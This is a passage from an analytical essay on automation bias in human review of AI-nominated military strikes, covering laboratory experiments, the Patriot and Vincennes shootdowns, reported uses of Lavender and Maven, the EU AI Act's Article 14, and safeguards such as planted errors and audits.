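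Delegating differs from approving because a person who delegates gives an instruction beforehand and may never see the resulting decisions, whereas a reviewer sees a specific proposal and decides whether to accept it. An equivalent test of approval would ask participants to sign a false report that the machine had already written. Signing may feel more like lying than setting a goal does, so the 12–16% figure is not a good guide to how reviewers behave.

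The participants who delegated also knew that cheating was wrong, whereas a reviewer who makes a commission error usually believes the recommendation is right. But a reviewer can come to resemble someone who delegates. If an officer tells a system to produce more targets and then approves its list in bulk, the vague instruction may matter more than the approval.

### Distress among drone crews

Some drone crews suffer from moral injury over the people they kill, which suggests that distance does not reliably remove people's sense of responsibility. Many had watched the target for hours or days beforehand and seen the bodies afterwards, so high-quality video may have removed much of the emotional distance that Cummings expects.

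It is harder to say how common this is. In *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators*, Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 operators and found that 4.3% had symptoms severe enough to meet the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Even this minority is difficult to explain if operators experience their work as a video game.

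The figure does not measure felt responsibility, though. People can develop PTSD from watching terrible things they did not cause, and can feel deep guilt without having PTSD. Shift work and long hours also put drone crews under strain, and military personnel may hide their symptoms for fear of losing their jobs.

The operators who feel no distress are just as hard to interpret, because some may be morally detached while others may feel fully responsible and believe that they acted rightly. So although distress is good evidence that distance does not always remove felt responsibility, we can infer little from a lack of distress about whether distance has removed it.

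The evidence from these drone crews is also more about distance than about deference to machines. Someone who approves names or coordinates from a list may see much less of the person targeted and do much less of the work, so the crews' guilt doesn't show that such a reviewer would feel the same.

### Do people who feel less responsible make more errors?

The moral buffer can cause commission errors only if feeling less responsible leads people to check less or defer to the machine more. The evidence for this link is weak. Students in Skitka's study who felt that the aid had let them off-load responsibility followed more wrong directives, but that correlation does not show which caused the other.

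Experiments suggest that how much people check can change without a change in how responsible they feel. Cymek's participants checked less when they had a partner, but did not report feeling significantly less liable. In the hiring experiment in *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), reminding people of their responsibility did not increase checking, but warning them about system errors did. Having a reason to doubt the machine may therefore affect checking more than a sense of duty does.

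In the delivery drone experiment, the people who felt least responsible made the best decisions, because the AI had removed every wrong option on the first nine flights. On the tenth, all the options were wrong, so the experiment couldn't test whether feeling more responsible would have helped people catch the AI's mistake.

None of these experiments changed how responsible people felt and then counted how often they followed a wrong recommendation that they could have caught. A new experiment could tell some participants that their approval is final and others that it is one opinion among several, while giving everyone the same time, evidence and machine. Before the first wrong recommendation, researchers would ask participants how responsible they felt, then record what they checked and what they approved. If the second group felt less responsible but caught just as many errors, a weaker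 sense of responsibility would be a moral concern but not a cause of automation bias.

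## How far do these findings carry over to approving strikes?

People who approve strikes can probably make the same kinds of mistakes the students and pilots made, but the experiments don't show how often. A person reviewing a planned strike usually has more time than a pilot with a fire warning. Most of the other differences make the reviewer's job harder, because evidence against the machine's recommendation is harder to find and mistakes take longer to discover.

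Two military accidents often raised in this debate are weaker evidence than they look. The Patriot operators had very little information that contradicted the machine, and on the USS Vincennes the machine was right.

### A cockpit and a target list

| | In the cockpit experiments | When approving a planned strike | Likely effect on commission errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable second source | Gauges that are always right, or five other signs of a fire | Images and reports that may be old, incomplete or already part of the machine's input | Raises them |
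| Cost of checking | A glance at another part of the display | Analysts' time, and sometimes new images | Raises them |
| Time allowed | Seconds or minutes | Hours or days, unless the list is long | Lowers them, if reviewers can use the time |
| When an error becomes known | On a real flight, usually by the time the aircraft has landed | Days or years later, or never | Raises them |
| Who suffers from an error | On a real flight, everyone on board, including the pilot | People the reviewer never meets | Probably raises them |
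| What the machine urges | Immediate action | Action that can often wait | Lowers them slightly |

Strike reviewers have no source as reliable as the students' gauges, and may not know which evidence the machine has already used. A wrong approval can kill people whether or not the reviewer had anything else to consult. If the reviewer had nothing else, though, the approval isn't strictly a commission error, which matters when deciding whether to blame them.

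The advantage in time depends on how many targets are on the list. A reviewer with ten hours has half an hour for each of 20 targets, but only 36 seconds for each of 1,000. Air defence crews don't have this advantage, because they must decide before the incoming threat arrives.

The second life-support experiment suggested that people check a machine more carefully once they have seen it fail. Late feedback therefore matters, because a reviewer who never hears about a mistaken strike doesn't learn from it to check more carefully.

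The effect of who gets hurt is the hardest to judge. If Cummings is right about distance, reviewers who are safe from their own mistakes should be less careful than pilots in a real aircraft. But the pilots in the experiments flew a simulator, where no one could be hurt, so the prospect of real deaths could make strike reviewers more careful than those pilots. Air defence crews may die if they ignore a real warning, which makes action bias more likely but also makes acting quickly more reasonable.

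### What the Patriot crew saw

On 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, a symbol on the battery's radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, got no reply and fired. They had about one minute to decide, compared with the ten seconds Cummings gives for vetoing the computer's solution.

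Kahn and colleagues use the Patriot as their example of a commission error. The Tornado case fits that description poorly, because the Patriot crew did check and the check seemed to confirm the threat. But the check wasn't independent, because the Patriot's computer already treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The crew were counting the same missing signal twice. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification system had a fault that the Tornado's crew didn't know about.

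The battery also lacked information that might have shown the machine was wrong. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had no wide view of the air traffic around them. They had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used, although the Tornado's fault might have disabled that signal too.

The crew could have checked the classification by waiting, since the inquiry found that the Patriot system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed them if the target had been a missile. The Army had also taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The crew may have followed the system because of this training rather than a mental shortcut.

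The inquiry also blamed the computer's criteria for classifying missiles. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were loose enough for a descending Tornado to meet them. With better criteria, a crew with the same minute to decide might never have seen the false symbol.

The British summary describes the operators as fully trained, while FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, calls them newly trained, and both may be true. The other Patriot shootdown killed Nathan White, an American pilot returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). The British inquiry did not cover his death, so its findings don't show whether that crew ignored evidence that the machine was wrong.

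### What the Vincennes crew missed

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with about 290 people on board, after mistaking it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to show that its combat system, Aegis, had tracked the airliner accurately and shown it climbing steadily. The crew told their captain that it was descending towards them. People often treat the case as one of blind faith in a computer because Aegis was an advanced system, but these findings are evidence against that reading.

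The mistake began when an operator briefly picked up an identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left, because the operator's equipment didn't automatically follow the airliner as it moved away. He announced an F-14, and the crew entered that label into the system. One officer suggested the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the room disputed the label.

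Another crew member then kept reporting that the aircraft was losing altitude, although the display at his own station showed it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed this on without looking at the console in front of him, which would have shown the climb. He testified that he had no reason to doubt his colleagues. The captain was occupied with a gun battle against small boats, and the large screens he was using couldn't show altitude.

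The Vincennes case was not a commission error, because Aegis gave the crew no wrong recommendation to follow and was not designed to identify types of aircraft. Some of the crew failed to check, as the students did, but they were trusting other people rather than a machine. Kahn and colleagues use the Navy's Aegis as an example of bias against automation, but the Vincennes fits that description only loosely, since nobody seems to have distrusted the display.

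The crew had only about seven minutes between the first radar detection and the decision to fire, and the captain knew of the threat for roughly four of them. The first report of a descent came 20 to 30 seconds before his decision. He had earlier received permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but had chosen to wait.

The correct altitude might not have saved the airliner. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought one piece of information was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered repeated warnings.

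The F-14 label is the part of the case most relevant to machine-nominated targets. It began as one person's guess, but Crist wrote that once it was in the system, it formed a "positive, authoritative identification". A reviewer who sees such a label on a screen may not be able to tell whether the machine generated it or a colleague typed it in.

### A robot that disagrees at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how easily a machine could change people's minds about a simulated drone strike. Participants saw eight aerial images one after another, each for about two-thirds of a second and each with a symbol marking either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence.

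A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participants. It had told them that it could process images but could make mistakes, and had stressed that the final decision was theirs. In fact, it disagreed at random in half of the 12 rounds. Participants then identified the target again and chose whether to fire a missile. They never found out whether they had been right.

| | First experiment (135 people) | Second experiment (423 people) |
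|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their identification when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Reversed their choice about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before the robot gave its view | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the first experiment, it made no difference whether people met a life-sized robot in the room or one on a screen. The second took place online and varied how human the robot seemed. Even when a plain machine displayed its verdict in a text box, people changed their identification 65% of the time, only slightly less often than with the more human versions.

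In the second experiment, people's accuracy after a disagreement fell to 41.3%, which is difficult to reconcile with the other results. Holbrook and colleagues report that people changed their minds less often when they had been right. If so, accuracy should have stayed above about 45%. The high rate of reversals doesn't depend on the accuracy figure.

These reversal rates measure something different from the 65% of wrong directives that Skitka's students followed, though the figures look close. Her students could look at a gauge that showed the right answer, while Holbrook's participants had only a hazy memory of an image. Those who changed their minds had also been less confident from the start, averaging about 49% in the first experiment, compared with 66% among those who did not. Changing one's mind can be sensible in that position if the adviser seems more capable, and people in the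 second experiment did, on average, rate the robot as better at the task than themselves.

They also had little chance of discovering that the robot was useless. Someone who is right 72% of the time should expect to disagree with an adviser who is right 90% of the time in about four of 12 rounds. The participants disagreed with the robot in six, only about two more.

The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so participants might have deferred just as often to a confident stranger. The participants were recruited from a university and online, not from the military, and Holbrook and colleagues state that the task does not resemble real targeting. Participants also made an initial decision before receiving the machine's advice, whereas a reviewer usually sees the nomination first and may never form a separate opinion.

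Participants were less willing to change their answer after first seeing civilians than after first seeing enemies. This suggests some reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. A reviewer who starts from a machine's list of enemies may feel less of this reluctance, because the machine has already classified the people on it as enemies.

People seem warier when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military dilemmas, several participants doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none described following its advice blindly. But people may reject a machine's advice on whether a strike is justified and still accept its identification of who is in the building. Participants may also act differently from how they wrote they would, since people don't like to admit to following advice blindly.

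### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known account of very short reviews is Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation of a system called Lavender, published in the magazine +972 in April 2024. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that early in the war in Gaza, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They did so even though an internal check had found the system wrong in about 10% of cases.

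The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts must examine each target independently. The officers' account and the military's reply can both be accurate only if the officers didn't follow the rules. Outsiders can't settle the question because there is no public record of individual reviews.

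If the officers' account is right, the 65% rate would be far too low for this case. Checking that a target is male can't reveal that he is the wrong man, so reviewers would have approved nearly all such mistakes however carefully they looked. This would also differ from automation bias in the laboratory, where people skipped checks that the experimenters wanted them to make. The officers described a procedure that did not require reviewers to check whether the target was the right man.

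### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the targeting data still classed it as military. In commercial satellite images, the school appeared fully separated from the base by 2017. One American analyst reportedly noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

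The dispute is about Maven, a targeting system that combines intelligence from many sources and is made by the American company Palantir. Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that the site was entered into Maven under its old classification and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. They said some staff at Central Command relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

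Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, gives a different account, also based mostly on unnamed sources. These sources blamed the people who had built the target list over decades and missed the changes. Albergotti adds that the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites it already knows about.

Both accounts trace the false classification to people, so they are less opposed than they sound. If staff also expected Maven to catch the mistake, they made an omission error. Approving the target was also a commission error if Maven recommended it and the reviewers could have found out what the building was.

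The reviewers could probably have discovered the school, since Albergotti points out that an internet search could have revealed it. But he also reports that people checking the target a day or two before the strike would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. The second source was easy to consult, but it seems to have been outside the reviewers' normal routine. None of the cockpit experiments tested this situation, because the experimenters always put the contrary evidence in front of the participants.

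Only some of this has official backing. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". That finding is about the duty to check and doesn't establish that anyone deferred to a machine. The Pentagon had not released its own report by October 2026, when The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to delay it further. Until the Pentagon releases it, over-reliance on Maven remains an allegation by officials whose evidence outsiders can't examine.

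The aftermath also shows how slowly information about a mistake can reach the people who might learn from it. Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that early assessments pointed to American responsibility within a week. But a fuller intelligence review had not begun by early July, and his sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews. An official told him that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review. Either way, people still approving strikes on Iran may have gone months without knowing what had gone wrong.

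### What else is known about human approval

The US government says that people make the decisions. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Lyngaas adds that the law makes commanders responsible for strikes but places no explicit limits on where in the process the military can use AI. Hegseth's statement could be true whether a reviewer studies every file or clicks through a list.

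The pace of the Iran campaign gives some reason for concern. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. In an interview quoted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that 50 to 100 people had needed six months to plan about 1,000 targets in the Iraq war, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks.

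Taken literally, that is about five minutes per target, assuming 12-hour days. Sankar was promoting his company's product and describing the preparation of targets, not their review. Faster preparation could leave more time for review if commanders kept the number of targets the same. In this war, they seem to have used much of the time saved to attack more targets sooner.

According to the Los Angeles Times, Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had also shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was not mandatory, and it is unclear whether it would have raised doubts about the site.

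Figures on Maven's accuracy don't measure how many of its nominations are wrong. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven is roughly 60% accurate at identifying objects. But recognising a lorry in an image is only one step towards nominating it as a target, and a known building like the school can be nominated without being recognised in an image.

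Evidence about the results of real strikes is just as hard to interpret. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after the US military introduced Maven there, and found no evidence that the system had reduced it. However, *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, Bureau of AI's summary of the investigation, notes that policy changes contributed to the rise. If commanders are allowed to attack more often, civilian deaths can rise even if reviewers are as careful as before.

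The Syrian case in that summary shows a further difficulty, because the machine may have made no mistake. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, a ground commander called in an attack, and two civilians died. The fatal error was the belief that the people in the vehicle were a threat, and the summary doesn't indicate whether Maven had any part in that.

### What happens to 1,000 nominations

Suppose a machine nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers approve all 900 correct nominations and 65% of the wrong ones, the rate at which Skitka's students followed wrong directives. They would approve 965 targets, of which 65, or about 6.7%, would be wrong. This is not an estimate for any real campaign, since nobody has measured how often people who approve strikes accept correct or wrong nominations.

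| | Correct targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve everything | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Reviewers approve 65% of the wrong nominations | 900 | 65 | 6.7% |
| Reviewers reject 35% of all nominations at random | 585 | 65 | 10% |
| Reviewers approve 65% of the wrong nominations, but the machine nominates twice as many targets | 1,800 | 130 | 6.7% |

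The second row supports keeping the review. Even reviewers who miss most of the machine's mistakes prevent 35 wrong strikes, each of which could have killed several people. The example also assumes, generously, that they reject no correct targets. The third row shows that reviewers could prevent just as many wrong strikes by rejecting a third of the list at random.

The last row covers the case where review gives false assurance. If commanders believe that reviewers will catch the machine's mistakes, they may feel able to attack many more of the targets it nominates. Once the list grows by more than about 54%, these reviewers let through more wrong strikes than the original list would have produced with no review. The military might also accept a less accurate machine because people are checking it. With 1,000 nominations, the benefit of review disappears once the machine's error rate rises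 from 10% to about 15%.

Whether review saves lives therefore depends partly on what the military would have done without it. If the military would have attacked the same 1,000 targets anyway, even a poor review helps. But if it would not have dared to attack so many without a person's approval, some of the wrong strikes happened because the review made the list seem safe.

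## What arrangements make approval a real check?

Organisations can make approval a better check by changing who decides, in what order, how much work each choice takes and who answers for it. The evidence comes mostly from doctors, students and online workers, and some of these arrangements are supported mainly by argument. Planting known errors among the recommendations is probably the most valuable arrangement, because organisations can use it to check whether the others are working.

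### Judging before seeing the recommendation

A reviewer who forms an opinion before seeing the machine's recommendation will notice when the two differ. Without that opinion, the reviewer may only look for reasons to accept the recommendation.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells on 20 slides, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the experts adopted an AI estimate that contradicted their own in 67 of 560 cases. The switch improved the answer in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38.

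Those 38 cases are about 7% of the total, but the experts could make this mistake only when they had been right and the AI was wrong. If there were 140 such cases, for example, the experts would have given up a correct answer in 27% of them. Every expert judged first, so the experiment can't show whether judging first reduced errors.

A 2024 trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues shows that people can act against their first judgement when they believe an AI has advised it. Players judged from another player's record whether that person would cooperate, then received advice. Among players who thought the other person very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of the control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44% of those who believed an AI had advised them to. Advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

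Judging first leaves a useful record of when people changed their minds. If a hospital had asked the pathologists to explain only their 67 switches, it would have covered all 38 harmful ones without requiring explanations for the other 493 estimates.

The method's main drawback is the time it takes, and it is harder to apply to a target list because a site's presence on the list shows that the machine nominated it. Reviewers could instead see recent images without labels, mixed with images of sites the machine had not nominated. Adding one such site per nomination would double the work. At Minab, though, a reviewer who had to identify the building before seeing its military label would have had more reason to look at a current image.

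### When rejection takes more work

Reviewers may approve a recommendation because rejecting it creates work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 online workers, who checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers scored each person on seven figures, four of which were wrong. A randomly chosen half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect. The others only had to mark it.

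People who had to enter a value accepted more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the correct ones. Bengio and colleagues' summary of the experiment mentions only the first effect. Overall accuracy was 68% for these people and 66% for the others, and a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics found no difference. Some people may have looked for the right value and found that the AI's figure was correct.

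The extra work therefore made people more likely to approve recommendations, whether right or wrong, and whether this does harm depends on the job. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, 60 of them wrong. If extra work makes reviewers approve 5 percentage points more of the wrong ones and 8 points more of the right ones, they will approve three more wrong recommendations and 75 more right ones. An office that checks emissions data would probably welcome that. An organisation that approves strikes might not, because each of the three extra errors could kill the wrong people.

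Online workers also have little stake in the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, all four of which tested experts on tasks that suited their work. Experts can still make these errors, as the radiologists and airline pilots did, but the effect may not be the same size for them as it was in the annotation experiment.

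The experiment is also relevant to choosing reviewers. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. But most of the scored figures were wrong, which favoured sceptics. With a machine that is right 94% of the time, the same scepticism could lower a reviewer's accuracy.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the machine's output and another correct it, so that rejecting the output creates no extra work for the person judging it. This requires more staff. Alternatively, every reviewer could enter the value they found before approving or rejecting the output, which makes approval slower too.

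Removing paperwork won't be enough if rejecting a recommendation also carries a professional risk. Jovchevski and colleagues write that NarxCare, a prescription-monitoring system, may flag doctors who depart from its recommendations as overprescribers, and that these doctors could even lose their licences. They also cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced their own professional risk.

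### Written reasons

A reviewer who must write down why a recommendation is right has to look for evidence before approving it. The written explanation also preserves the reviewer's account before phantom memories like the pilots' can distort it.

The best evidence for this arrangement is indirect. Students who expected to answer for their accuracy made fewer errors, and process accountability can help if the required process includes real checking. But the annotation experiment suggests that people will avoid whichever choice requires more writing, so the form should require as much writing to approve as to reject.

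"The system is usually right" shouldn't count as a reason for approval, because a reviewer could write it about every recommendation without looking at any of them. A better approval form would ask for one piece of evidence that the machine did not supply and any evidence against the recommendation.

The reviewer also has to supply the reasons for the decision. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which explanations of a system's output did not consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions, and sometimes led them to accept more of them. In a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, people trusted an aid more after learning why it might make mistakes, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

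If writing a reason takes two minutes per case, a list of 1,000 cases takes about 33 hours longer to review. Reviewers under pressure may also paste in the same sentence each time. An auditor can easily spot repeated sentences, but reasons that a reviewer generated with an AI system are harder to detect.

### Planting known errors

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers check recommendations by inserting wrong ones, as the experimenters did, and counting how many the reviewers approve. Telling reviewers which ones they missed might also make them more careful, since students in the second life-support experiment made fewer errors after seeing the aid fail.

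Beck and colleagues propose placing cases with planted errors throughout a task and adapting the work to how people perform. Their results show why the planted errors must resemble the machine's real ones.

| Error in the AI's figure | Share that participants caught |
|---|---|
| A misspelt or invented number | 82% |
| A number from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% |
| A number that broke the rules of the task | 31% |

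An auditor who planted only mistyped numbers would conclude that reviewers caught 82% of errors, even though they missed more than two-thirds of the errors that required understanding the rules. Similarly, planting wrong coordinates in a target list would not test whether reviewers notice that a military building has become a school.

A few planted errors are enough to identify someone who approves everything, because a reviewer who catches 80% of errors would miss three in a row less than 1% of the time. Showing that someone is careful takes many more. A reviewer must catch 59 in a row before the organisation can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5%. The test also needs recommendations known to be correct, to identify reviewers who reject everything.

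In live military work, someone must remove each planted target before anyone acts on it, and a failure at that step could kill people. Exercises avoid this danger, but reviewers who know they are in an exercise may check more carefully than usual.

Timing reviewers takes less work but is much less informative. Participants in the annotation experiment spent an average of 55 seconds on a figure whether they judged it correctly or not. A review of a few seconds can show that the reviewer had no time to check the recommendation, but a longer review doesn't show that the reviewer checked it.

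### Auditing approvals as closely as rejections

Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 recommendations, 60 of them wrong, and approves all the right ones and 39 of the wrong ones. If the organisation audits only the 21 rejections, it will find no mistakes. If it audits a random 10% of all decisions, it will check about 98 approvals and should find about four wrong ones.

Giving every decision an equal chance of audit removes the incentive to approve in order to avoid scrutiny. Auditing equal numbers of approvals and rejections would leave that incentive in place, because auditing 21 of each would cover every rejection but only about 2% of approvals.

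The evidence for this is also indirect. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that uneven audits put reviewers who disagree with the machine at a disadvantage, and the NarxCare example fits their argument, but neither tests whether auditing evenly reduces errors. A 10% sample takes almost five times as many audits as checking the 21 rejections. Auditors also need evidence of their own, because comparing an approval with the machine's output would only confirm that the reviewer agreed with the machine.

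### One approver or two

Naming a single approver means nobody can assume someone else has checked, but it also removes the second chance to catch an error and concentrates blame on one person.

Cummings recommends involving as few people as possible in a decision, to limit social loafing, but the EU's AI Act requires more people for some biometric identification systems. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14* bars anyone from acting on such an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. The text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya includes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. The second check can therefore be dropped in some cases where a wrong identification could lead to someone's detention.

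An organisation can limit loafing and keep the second check by naming two people and judging each on their own work. This arrangement worked best in Cymek's experiments on shared monitoring. The Act requires separate verification, which partly achieves this, but paragraph 5 doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer, or require anyone to measure each person's accuracy.

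### What the AI Act says about automation bias

Article 14 also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee those systems "to remain aware" that they may over-rely on the output. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

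In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Their main criticism is that it calls for awareness of the bias rather than fewer errors. Providers may treat this as a duty to include a warning in the instructions. A warning is unlikely to be enough, since students trained to recognise the bias still followed many wrong directives. Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading because Article 14 also requires effective oversight.

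The Act also places this duty on the provider, who designs the interface, although the organisation using the system controls the reviewers' workload and working conditions. A separate article requires that organisation to assign reviewers who are competent and trained, and to give them enough support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this should include making them aware of automation bias, which the article does not mention.

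Enforcement is also difficult because awareness is a state of mind and a single wrong approval does not prove automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that traditional compliance tests can't easily cover effective oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight scheme for the bias could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that legislators would impose the cost on every high-risk system. They also warn that reviewers may overcorrect and reject good recommendations, harming the people those recommendations concern.

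EU data protection law sets a stricter test of whether a person really made a decision. In a case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the lender's decision depended decisively on the automated score, even if a person could depart from it. In Laux and Ruschemeier's view, a company could therefore follow Article 14 and still be making an automated decision.

Article 14 does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which the Act excludes in a passage quoted by Verfassungsblog, a legal commentary site. The legislators considered public international law the more appropriate framework for military AI, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*. A European army that used AI only to nominate targets would therefore have no duty under the Act to warn reviewers about automation bias or to have a second person confirm an identification.

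### What is wrong with deferring to a machine

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that following a machine can be rational, especially if it reliably outperforms people. They are concerned about people who follow it despite knowing of evidence that it is wrong. They argue that this interferes with the reviewer's autonomy and with a duty to the people affected.

In the main example of lost autonomy, a system classifies a lung nodule as benign. A radiologist sees irregular edges, knows the patient has smoked heavily, and concludes that the nodule is probably not benign. If the radiologist still discharges the patient because the system is supposedly more reliable, the radiologist is acting against their own conclusion.

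This argument doesn't cover radiologists who doubt their judgement, since trusting the system more may be their own reasoned choice. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that someone who keeps deferring after repeated errors may no longer be revising their beliefs properly. They also argue that institutions can weaken people's confidence in their right to decide, by making it hard to disagree and giving them little practice at judging for themselves.

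Their moral argument for human approval is that someone has to weigh the reasons for and against each particular lethal action. A reviewer who approves one only because the system is generally reliable has not weighed those reasons.

A machine's reliability is still relevant evidence. Suppose its nominations are right 94% of the time, and a sensor that is right 90% of the time contradicts one of them. If their errors are independent, the nomination still has about a 64% chance of being right. The reviewer can reasonably believe the machine over the sensor, but must also decide whether a 36% chance of attacking the wrong target is acceptable, and cannot decide that from the machine's record.

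### The case for friction, and what it costs

Jovchevski and colleagues propose adding deliberate friction, design features that make people stop and think before they accept a recommendation. One is a "Reflection Machine", which shows reviewers questions such as what other explanation might fit the evidence. Another is a "defeater", a warning that a recommendation may rest on unreliable data or that other evidence contradicts it.

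At Minab, a defeater could have warned that the site's classification was old, or displayed a recent image of the school. But it could only have shown evidence it had access to, which may not have included the changes one analyst reportedly recorded in a separate system. Reviewers who get used to such warnings may also treat their absence as clearance, which would cause new omission errors.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue for adding friction but do not test whether it reduces commission errors. A defeater should be more informative than the "Verify" prompt that proved ineffective in Skitka's experiment, because it appears only when there is a specific reason for doubt. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that too many warnings could overload reviewers, and that people may learn to answer a Reflection Machine's questions mechanically.

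The strongest objection to friction is that the time it takes may be needed to protect lives. A pause for reflection could have killed the Patriot crew if the Tornado had been a missile. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore limit their proposal to tasks without severe time pressure.

Even for planned strikes, friction could cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose that, in a list of 1,000 nominations, 940 are correct and friction prevents 20 wrong strikes that would each have killed three people. That saves 60 lives, but the delay does more harm than good if it leads to more than 60 deaths, or about one for every 16 correct strikes. Delaying an attack on a rocket launcher that is about to fire could easily have that effect, though a strike on a fixed building can usually wait.

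Air defence crews can do some of the deliberation in advance. For example, the Army could have examined the Patriot's loose criteria for classifying missiles before the war, without slowing anyone down in battle. For other targets, commanders could skip the extra questions when delay is dangerous, but this would give them a reason to call more targets urgent, so auditors would also need to check claims of urgency.
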